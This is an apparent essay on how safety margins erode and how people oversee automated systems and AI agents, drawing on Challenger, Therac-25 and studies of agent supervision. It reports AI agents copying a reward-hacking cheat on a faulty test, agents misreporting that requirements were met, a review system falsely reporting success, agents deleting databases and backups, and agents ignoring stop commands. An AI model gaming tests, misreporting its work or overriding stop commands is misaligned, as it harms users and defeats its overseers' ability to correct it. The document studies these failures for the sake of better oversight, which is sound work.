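The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the classifiers often identified these cases by the user's regret. People who regret following advice will rate it badly. Someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false, so they have no reason to complain. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that a conversation left the user with accurate beliefs.

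The classifiers are a weakness too. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the classifications came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. The patterns in the study are more reliable than the exact rates.

Developers often train models on people's preferences, so people's liking for agreement can affect later models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that encouraged such deference. At least on these prompts, training with this model would not have corrected the problem.

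### Do agents question instructions?

An agent can question an instruction by asking what the user meant or by objecting before it starts. It is harder to tell how often agents do this than how often they stop, because many stops are for other reasons. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who repeatedly have to approve an agent's next step. An agent that asks "May I send these 400 emails?" is requesting permission, which the charity's director will give if she still thinks weekly appeals are a good idea.

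The number of approval prompts is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would notice a bad instruction. Testing that would require giving the agent a mix of good and bad instructions and recording how many of each it questioned. The Reddit posts are a rough version of the bad-instruction half of this test for chatbots giving advice, which failed to object about half the time. That rate may not apply to agents, which can often check an instruction against files or other facts.

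### When a challenge does more harm than good

An agent that questioned everything would be little use. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 instructions are bad, and an agent questions 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, like the colleague in the earlier example. It will question six bad instructions and about 50 good ones, so only about one question in nine will be justified. If each question takes two minutes to answer, the user spends about 19 minutes for every bad instruction the agent catches. That is worthwhile before an irreversible payment, but not when the user is choosing a font.

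Too many questions can also make people stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. In 1989, Norman made a similar complaint about cockpits and control rooms, where each instrument might have its own alarm and the alarms were often unreliable. If the user in the example dismisses half of the agent's questions unread, the questions will prevent at most about three bad instructions instead of six.

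Users also have a right to make their own decisions, including some that others would consider unwise. Sharma and colleagues do not regard deferring to an AI system as harmful in itself, and they warn that a system that substitutes its own values for the user's can disempower the user, even with good intentions. This matters most when the user and the system disagree about the goal. Asking whether R means Rozo or Romeo helps the user do what they already want, but an agent that keeps arguing with someone who has decided to leave a well-paid job to care for a parent may be interfering with that person's own choice. The agent can still point out a relevant fact, such as the date a pension entitlement begins, and then carry out the instruction.

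## How a record of success wears away safety margins

When a questionable instruction turns out well, it is easier to give the next time. Over years, the shortcut can become the usual way of working, and the organisation can lose much of its safety margin without anyone having decided to give it up.

### Pressure towards an unseen boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement within three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers favour the cheaper variations and workers favour the easier ones. Both pressures push the work away from bankruptcy and overload, and so towards the safety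 boundary.

A company's accounts show how close it is to bankruptcy, and staff know when they are overloaded. The safety boundary is harder to see, especially when several safeguards protect against the same accident, because losing one has no visible effect while the others hold.

Suppose a chemical plant has three independent safeguards against a tank overflowing. Without them the tank would overflow 100 times a year, and each safeguard fails once in every 100 times it is needed.

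| Safeguards in use | Expected overflows |
|---|---|
| 3 | One in 10,000 years |
| 2 | One in 100 years |
| 1 | One a year |

How far one group can safely cut safeguards depends on what the other groups have done. If the maintenance department gives up one safeguard, it saves money at once, and the plant still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an overflow. The department might reasonably accept that risk. But if the operators have already switched off another safeguard, giving up the same one leads to about one overflow a year.

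Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the accident includes added equipment, excess passengers, the design of the berths, time pressure from managers and a changed docking procedure. Different people made the decisions behind these factors at different times. Each was trying to keep costs down in their own part of the business, and none could see the combined effect on the ship.

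Safety campaigns counteract the loss of safety margins, but Rasmussen thinks they work only while someone keeps up the pressure. Widening the margin may not help for long either, because people tend to use it up. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. His model describes a tendency without quantifying it, so a manager cannot use it to work out how fast a company's margin is shrinking or how much is left.

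### Challenger's O-rings

The US space shuttle's shrinking safety margins are unusually well documented because NASA recovered and inspected its two booster rockets after nearly every flight. These solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, both increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

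| Flight | What inspectors found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Engineers calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings in both boosters, on the coldest launch so far (53°F) | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
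| April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had lost 0.032 | The project manager imposed a launch constraint, then waived it before each later flight |

The calculated maximum erosion was only about 5% below what a ring had survived in the test. A later test raised the tolerable erosion to 0.125 inches, but the erosion in April 1985 exceeded that too.

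One of the safety checks made the damage more frequent. Technicians tested the seals by pumping air into each joint, but the putty that protected the rings from heat could hold the pressure itself and hide a ring that did not seal. Higher pressure broke through the putty and tested the ring properly, but it left holes in the putty that could direct hot gas onto the ring in flight. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with ring damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88% as the test pressure increased. NASA and Thiokol knew that the holes could cause erosion, but they kept the higher pressure to be sure that the rings could seal.

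Cold also made the rings slower to seal. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the joint opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended. On 28 January 1986 Challenger took off with its joints at about 31°F. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

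The night before the Challenger launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below.

### Feynman's objection

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, thought NASA was treating luck as evidence. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The flight record could hardly show which estimate was right, because twenty-four successful flights in a row are only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'.

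Feynman objected mainly to how officials interpreted the damage. Erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius, and a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has not collapsed, but it has no safety factor, because its designers meant it to carry that load without cracking. The crack shows that they misunderstood something, so they cannot assume the next crack will stop at the same depth.

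The calculated maximum erosion did not resolve this objection, because engineers had fitted the formula behind it to earlier data, and some of the measurements were twice what the curve predicted.

Feynman found that the rules for the shuttle's main engines had been relaxed in a similar way. The original rule allowed an engine to run for half as long as two test engines had run without failing. For one set of turbine blades, the earliest known cracks had appeared by 1,375 seconds of running, and the limit became 1,375 seconds instead of half that. Officials then argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke. Feynman accepted that this might be right, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. All three main engines worked on Challenger's last flight, so a relaxed rule does not always lead to an accident.

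### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA's engineers and managers came to accept the damage. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that her 1996 book on the launch decision popularised the term normalisation of deviance. The term describes how people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because no harm has followed it.

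Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that each decision made sense to the people who took it. The shuttle was experimental, and many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. After a flight with damaged rings, the next might have little or no damage, which suggested that a repair had worked. The damage in January 1985 followed exceptionally cold weather for Florida, which seemed unlikely to recur. Later, damage became so common that it looked like a normal part of how the boosters worked. NASA did stop flights for obviously dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, but tight schedules and budgets left little room to study ambiguous ones thoroughly.

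NASA's reviews did not correct this, because senior reviewers depended on the analysis that project teams sent them. After the cold flight in January 1985, Thiokol wrote an 18-page briefing that identified low temperature as a concern. The version that reached the top-level review was one page long and did not mention temperature.

Feynman compared flying with eroded rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little evidence that you will survive the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis as well as successful flights had convinced people it was safe to fly.

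The events of 1985 seem to show that Vaughan was right about what people at NASA believed, and that Feynman was right about how little evidence they had for it. When the ring lost 0.171 inches, NASA had an engineering explanation. It held that the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches applied only to rings that sealed, and that this ring could never have sealed but had passed a pressure test too weak to reveal the fault. People who are knowingly gambling don't behave that way. But the explanation came after the prediction had failed, and NASA kept flying although no one had yet shown that the joints were safe.

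### The fault that only blew fuses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, partly because of a software fault. The same fault had existed in an older machine, whose design kept it from causing harm. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the fault's history.

The manufacturer, AECL, had reused software from earlier models. The Therac-20, one of those models, also had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state whatever its software does. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

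On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip that she quickly corrected. But the machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss part of a change made during that time, leaving some settings for X-rays and others for electrons. The machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a dose well below the one prescribed. It often paused for minor reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient, whose prescribed dose was 180 rads, probably received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. A second patient at Tyler received a similar overdose in April and also died.

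The hospital's physicist and the operator eventually reproduced the fault. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, which the operator could do because she had so much practice.

Fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago had been tripping for years, sometimes three times a week when new students were learning to use it. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at Chicago found that the students' unusual ways of editing were triggering the same software fault that had caused those accidents. The fault had been only a nuisance because the protective circuits had kept the beam off every time.

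The Therac-20's safety record depended on its software and its interlocks working together, much as airlines' good safety records depended partly on pilots who recovered when automation confused them.

AECL's safety analysis could not have revealed this, because it left out software errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a switch, modified the machines and claimed that the changes had made them at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim to explain why they had not suspected an overdose when a patient developed striped burns.

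Leveson and Turner could not obtain detailed information about AECL's management or software development, so it is unclear whether earlier success, cost or something else led the company to leave out the interlocks. They also warn against blaming the accidents on a single software error. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software often controlled even the hardware backups still in use.

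### A fixed limit and a growing position

A safety margin can also shrink while the rule that protects it stays the same. Many banks limit a trader's value at risk, the loss that a position should exceed on only one day in 100. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution, that loss is 2.33 standard deviations, so the largest position a trader can hold is

largest position = limit / (2.33 × daily volatility)

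where volatility is the standard deviation of daily price changes. The table shows what happens under a limit of $1 million when volatility halves.

| Daily volatility | Largest position | Loss if the price falls 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $21.5 million | $0.86 million |
| 1% | $42.9 million | $1.72 million |

The larger position is reasonable if the market has become calmer. Under a normal distribution, a fall of at least 4% should happen about once every two months at 2% volatility, but only once in roughly 125 years of trading at 1%. But banks typically estimate volatility from past prices, and a quiet period can be luck. If the true figure is still 2%, the trader's value at risk is $2 million, twice the limit, while the risk report shows $1 million.

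When measured volatility goes back up to 2%, the trader must sell half of the larger position to stay within the limit. If many banks have to sell at once, prices fall further and volatility rises again, which forces more sales. Together the banks have made the market less stable, even though each followed its own rule.

The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov described a related effect in a 2014 paper, which they called the volatility paradox. In their mathematical model of an economy, financial firms borrow more when outside shocks are small, so severe crises remain possible even then.

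In another 2014 paper, Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found that large US banks held more assets per dollar of their own capital when value at risk per dollar of assets was low. In the crisis of 2007–08, this measure of risk rose sharply and the banks cut back. Limits on value at risk could explain the cuts, but lenders were also withdrawing money from the banks, which could have forced them to cut back too.

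### AI agents that copy an accepted cheat

Organisations usually take years to turn an exception into a habit, but AI agents that read one another's work may do so much faster. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that code could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could open a record of their teammates' work and saw a cheat marked as accepted.

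These figures are for one OpenAI model, and models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

The agents seem to have taken the acceptance partly as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high, so the agents may also have copied the cheat because it showed them how to pass the test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often agents copy cheats in ordinary use. Unlike NASA's engineers, the agents were breaking an explicit rule, and a single example was enough to change their behavior.

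### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

The accounts of Challenger, the Herald and the Therac-25 start with an accident and work backwards. Anyone who knows that an O-ring failed will search the files for warnings about O-rings and find some. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that without immediate action "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". His memo would be more useful as evidence if we knew how many equally urgent warnings engineers wrote about parts that never failed.

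Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. It differs from outcome bias, which affects how people judge the quality of a decision. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events such as a nineteenth-century war. Those who had been told how an event ended rated that ending as more likely than those who had not been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

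David Woods and Richard Cook argued in a 1999 chapter on human error that accident investigators who know the outcome tend to simplify the problem people faced. They see which signal mattered but lose sight of the other signals, the uncertainty and the conflicting goals. Woods and Cook recommend asking why an action made sense to the person who took it, given their knowledge, attention and aims. Vaughan does much the same for NASA, which makes her account more convincing than a list of missed warnings.

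The pattern of joint damage in cold weather was in the data before Challenger's launch, but it was much clearer in hindsight, to someone who knew which kind of joint to look at. The Commission's comparison covers only the joints between booster segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. One of its 20 warm flights has to be excluded because the boosters sank and nobody inspected them. That leaves 23 flights, seven of them with damage, including the four coldest. If temperature had no effect, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven by chance about once in 250 times. But engineers were also worried about the nozzle joints, which were often damaged in warm weather. Counting damage to either kind of joint gives 14 damaged flights out of 23, and chance would then put the four coldest among them about once in nine times.

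Looking only at accidents can also make relaxed safety rules seem like a cause when they are not. Suppose nine companies in ten relax at least one safety rule over a decade. Investigators will then find a relaxed rule before about 90% of accidents, even if relaxing rules does not make accidents more likely. Rasmussen writes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and points out that civil servants can strike simply by "working-according-to-rules". After an accident, it will therefore be easy to find someone who broke a rule.

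The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 looks like a second test of Vaughan's theory. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on earlier flights, NASA had come to accept it, and then a piece fatally damaged the shuttle. The repetition makes it less likely that the Challenger story is only a product of hindsight. But the two cases are not fully independent, because Vaughan worked for the board that investigated Columbia, and the board compared its findings with her earlier research. Both cases also involve NASA, and both ended in an accident.

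### Evidence from before an accident

A prediction written down in advance can be checked without hindsight. NASA's engineers had said that O-ring erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, but in April 1985 it reached 0.171 inches. They could see that this contradicted the analysis without knowing about the Challenger accident.

The direction of changes to an organisation's limits is weaker evidence. If every new finding leads to a looser limit, people may be fitting the limit to whatever has happened. But engineers often start with cautious limits and relax them as they learn more, and some margins are larger than they need to be. Rasmussen suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that people will erode in unpredictable ways. The important question is whether a limit changed because someone learned how the system fails or only because it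 had not failed yet.

Measuring a margin against a fixed standard can reveal a change that the usual reports leave out. In the trading example, value at risk stays at $1 million while the loss from a 4% fall doubles. A bank could see this before losing any money, although it would still have to judge how likely such a fall was.

To show that shrinking margins lead to accidents, researchers also need cases in which no accident followed. Finance has better data of this kind than most industries. A 2018 study by Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer used records from many countries over roughly two centuries, including long periods without a crisis. Unusually low volatility tended to precede rapid growth in lending and a higher risk of a banking crisis. Because the study did not select only countries that had crises, selection bias is much less of a concern, though other causes could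 still explain part of the link.

Similar research on industrial accidents would need a very large sample. Suppose shrinking margins double a company's yearly risk of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If researchers followed 1,000 companies with shrinking margins and 1,000 without for ten years, they would expect 20 accidents in the first group and 10 in the second. Even if the two groups were equally safe, chance would split 30 accidents at least that unevenly about one time in ten. Researchers would learn more quickly by counting frequent events such as blown fuses or eroded seals, but they would have to show that companies with more of these events also have more accidents.

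## Ways to expose hidden trouble

A company that cannot wait decades for accident data can look for trouble directly, for example by redesigning what its supervisors see or by planting a fault to see whether anyone notices. But these measures can fail without anyone realising, because supervisors who get a better view of a machine's work may trust it more without finding more of its errors.

### A clearer view that exposed no more errors

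*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an AI agent that looks things up and places orders on the web. The agent's interface, Magentic-UI, lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs and could step in at any time. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The evidence was on the screen, but participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result.

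The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's steps. People recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

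For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full interface and linked each item to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
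| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts here are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. The new interface's small advantage in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the old one. Participants missed 11 wrong answers with each interface, but they were more confident about those mistakes with the new one. The sample is too small to settle either result. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, so a real improvement is possible. The interval for the rise in confidence after a miss, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

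The checklist may have misled people because it relied on the agent's own reports, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants could also search the web themselves with either interface, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two.

The study suggests judging any remedy by whether it helps people find more errors or recover better from the ones they miss. A remedy that raises only their confidence strengthens the illusion of control. Saving time can help indirectly if people use it to check more work, but participants' judgements were only about 5% faster overall.

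### Displays of effort and margin

An obvious remedy for masking is to display the corrective effort and the remaining margin. Dividing one by the growth of the other gives a supervisor something even more useful:

time left = margin / growth in effort per minute

At minute 5 in the earlier model of a controller with a growing fault, the display would show five and a half minutes left. A supervisor who needs three minutes to respond could set an alarm to sound when three minutes remain, which would leave just enough time. On China Airlines Flight 006, such a display would probably have made the autopilot's shrinking margin easier to notice than the turning control wheel did.

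If every margin had an alarm, even rare false warnings would add up. In a cockpit with 50 such alarms, each independently giving a false warning on 1% of flights, the crew would hear at least one false alarm on 39% of flights. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that too many alerts could obscure the cues a crew needed, and that false alerts could prompt crews to do the wrong thing. Because the re-analysis covered only flights with problems, it cannot show how often alarms help.

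A gauge doesn't interrupt anyone, but it only helps if someone looks at it. Designers could use gauges for most margins and keep alarms for those that are about to run out. The main evidence for this approach comes from accidents in which crews couldn't see how much margin they had left, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of accident rates with and without the displays. Gauges also depend on accurate sensors, and would not have revealed the Royal Majesty's drift.

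### Independent references for agents

Finding silent errors requires checking the work against something that does not share them. A green tick based on an agent's own report does not provide such a check, but a review by a different company's AI model might partly do so. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had such a model review a coding agent's work 20 times. It raised a substantial point in eight of those reviews, but with so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

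The review system also had silent errors. When Xu and Chen deliberately cut off part of the material sent for review, an earlier version of the system still reported success. They later found that it counted a review as complete even if the reviewing program had ended with an error. A supervisor who relied on these reports would have believed that a second model had checked all the work.

People who use the finished product can provide a good independent check. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes 22 recorded incidents in a live agent system. People caught about 70% of them by looking at the output as a user would. Automated tests caught almost none of the failures that looked plausible. Audits did not prevent any new incidents, but they blocked 87% of repeats.

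The developers therefore built a program that checks every day for each known kind of plausible failure. It can find a repeat within 24 hours, whereas the original incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. It found none of the four incidents that the developers had held back to test it. The program can therefore help people recover faster from familiar errors, which leaves them more time to look for new ones.

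### Planned manual operation

Regular manual work can counter the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but operators may avoid practising. According to SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, pilots who depend on automation are reluctant to use it less, partly because they lack confidence in their manual flying. An airline that wants pilots to stay in practice therefore has to schedule manual flying.

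Practising on the real system carries some risk. Suppose automation fails on one flight in 10,000, and regular practice cuts the share of failures pilots handle badly from 20% to 5%. Practice would then prevent 1.5 bad outcomes per 100,000 flights. If pilots flew 5% of flights by hand for practice, this would prevent more bad outcomes than it caused as long as flying by hand added fewer than three per 10,000 manual flights. Practising in good weather lowers that risk, and a simulator removes it but is somewhat less realistic.

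The same idea could apply to work with AI agents. One AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. Doing one job in 20 by hand would preserve some skill and give the user a result to compare with the agent's. The evidence that skills fade is much stronger than the evidence on how much skill manual practice would restore.

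### False threats in baggage screening

Real bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that airport screeners could work for years without seeing one, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and immediately learns whether it was projected.

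Planting known errors in people's work is a way to estimate how many real errors they miss. If a bookkeeper finds 8 of 20 planted errors, along with 12 real ones, she is probably catching about 40% of errors, so there were about 30 real ones and about 18 remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested that assumption in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using four years of data from a European airport on 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected threats. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners whose detection rate for projected threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But the screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower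 rate than for projected ones. Projected images therefore help to tell good screeners from poor ones, but they overstate how well either group would detect a real threat.

The measurement required about 100 projected threats per screener for a rough comparison, and two to five times as many for decisions with consequences for an individual. It also became less informative as detection rates rose, whether because screeners improved or because they had learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend continuing covert tests alongside threat projection. A screener who has seen only projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that no image was projected.

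Some methods improve detection rather than just measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T made students better at finding the rare Ts in the other 250, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

In a later experiment, students looked for both T and O. The more often the extra displays contained one letter, the more the students improved at finding that letter. Eye tracking suggested that their eyes went more readily to shapes like the planted ones, not that they searched more thoroughly. Planting familiar errors may therefore do little to help people find new kinds.

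An experiment modelled on breast screening had less encouraging results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested the usual arrangement, in which two people read every image, against a single reader who also saw many planted targets. When the targets were more realistic, planting them raised both correct detections and false alarms. People reported targets more readily, but there was no convincing sign that they had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. That could be a good trade at an airport, where a false alarm leads only to a bag search, but in breast screening it means calling healthy women back for tests. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. However, they compared planted targets with a second reader, which is a harder test than comparing them with no remedy at all.

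Whatever effect planted faults have, supervisors need to encounter them repeatedly, because a single visible failure seems to make people more careful only briefly.

### Deliberate failures in software

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program Netflix engineers use to shut down randomly chosen virtual machines while they are serving customers. The program runs only during working hours so that engineers can respond quickly if a service fails.

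When one part of Netflix's system fails, others often compensate, for example by fetching data from a slower source. This hides the failure from customers, but nobody knows whether the system could survive another one. To find out, engineers make a service fail for a small group of users and compare how many of them start a video with how many do in a group whose service works normally. They also watch for signs of strain, such as slower responses between services, and may stop the experiment if these get worse, even if customers are still unaffected.

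Basiri and colleagues report that Netflix's engineers now routinely design services to survive the loss of a machine. They give no outage figures from before and after, so the size of the benefit is unclear. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014) argues that engineers should compare the reliability they lose by deliberately causing failures with the reliability they gain. Causing failures on purpose suits video streaming, where a failed experiment annoys a few customers, much better than it would suit an aircraft in flight.

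### Warnings about the ground

A terrain warning helps when nobody has questioned a crew's plan, because it alerts them that they are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. The first version, which US airlines had to carry from 1974, used a radar altimeter. Flight Safety Foundation explains that this version could barely detect terrain ahead, so it gave little warning of steeply rising ground. In the 1990s Honeywell developed a version that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the world's terrain, which is independent of the crew's plan.

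After the Cali crash, the US aviation regulator (FAA) commissioned two studies of past crashes into terrain. Researchers concluded that the newer terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) could have prevented 95–100% of them. The FAA then required it on most turbine-powered aeroplanes by March 2005. The FAA report *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006) states that no US-registered aeroplane equipped with TAWS had crashed this way. That record was still short. If equipped aircraft had made 20 million flights by then, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on the crash rate of about one in 7 million flights.

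Longer records are also encouraging. Honeywell's Don Bateman, who led the system's development, calculated that the risk for large jets registered in North America and western Europe had fallen by a factor of 100 since 1975, to one crash in 93 million flights. FlightGlobal's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall* reports that he put the risk elsewhere at one in 16 million and called it "stagnant". But the figures imply that the risk in North America and western Europe was about one in 930,000 in 1975. If the risk elsewhere was already one in 16 million that year, the rest of the world was 17 times safer, which is hard to believe.

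Bateman credits the warnings with only part of the improvement, and Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* also credits electronic displays and better navigation. More direct evidence comes from Bateman's count, reported by FlightGlobal, of over 30 incidents in which the newer equipment gave crews a timely warning. Some of these aircraft might have avoided a crash anyway, but each warning gave the crew a chance to recover.

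The main drawback is false warnings. The FAA wanted to be sure that these would be rare in helicopters before it required the system in them. Crews also have to obey the real warnings, and airline crews practise the response in simulators until it is instinctive. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, reports that airline crashes of this kind fell by 98% over two decades but says that business aviation remains at risk. It has surveyed pilots about what affects whether they comply with warnings.

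The designers of a terrain warning have an advantage over the designers of an AI agent, because no crew ever wants to hit a mountain, whereas few instructions to an agent are wrong in every situation. An agent can still have firm objections to a few instructions, such as one to delete a database together with its only backup.

### Decision records and premortems

A decision record is a note people write before they know the result, stating what they expect to happen, how likely they think it is and what would change their minds. It helps counter outcome bias because a reviewer can judge the decision against what its makers knew. If the museum manager who shut down a boiler had kept one, she would have had to enter the chance of a cold spell and might have checked the forecast.

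Records also make it possible to test people's estimates. If a manager gives each of 30 events a one-in-three chance and about ten of them happen, her estimates look sound. If 20 happen, she is underestimating those risks, even if every decision has turned out well so far.

An automatic log of what an agent did is a better source than the agent's later summary, which is less useful when nothing else can confirm it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examined the records that a coding agent produced while building nine software features. Some of these records were the agent's own account, and nobody could check them against a transcript. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the controls prevented any errors.

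In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why before the group discusses the answers. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. It helps when nobody has challenged the intent behind a plan, because it makes finding objections everyone's job rather than an act of disloyalty.

Experiments support parts of this idea. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people came up with more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when it was only a possibility, though more reasons are not necessarily better ones. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than other methods did, such as listing arguments for and against it. But a method that lowered confidence in good and bad plans equally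 would not help people choose between them. A better test would give teams some plans with known flaws and some without, then count how many flaws they found and how many good plans they rejected. A premortem takes perhaps an hour, so it would not have to prevent many mistakes to be worthwhile.

### Where an agent should pause

Some agents act too quickly for anyone to stop them. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 reported incidents involving AI systems. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. Another agent kept deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop. A third, meant to clear one project's temporary files, deleted a whole section of a drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. A stop button would have been little use in these cases, though publicised incidents do not show how often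 such failures happen.

The best place for a pause is just before the first step that a person can't reverse. A charity's agent could choose recipients and draft an appeal without asking, but it should stop before sending the emails. Designers can also move the irreversible step later by having the agent work on a copy or keep deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days. This gives people more time to undo mistakes and fewer actions to approve.

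For reversible work, the interval between reviews depends on what an error costs. Suppose a review takes five minutes and catches every error, one step in 1,000 goes wrong, and redoing a step takes a minute. If the user reviews the work every k steps, an error spoils about k/2 steps before the review, so the cost in minutes per step is roughly

5/k + 0.001 × k/2

This is lowest, at 0.1 minutes, when k = 100. Reviewing every ten steps would make it five times as high. Real systems tend to pause sooner than every 100 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Stopping this often may be sensible if errors are common or hard to undo, or if reviews are quick.

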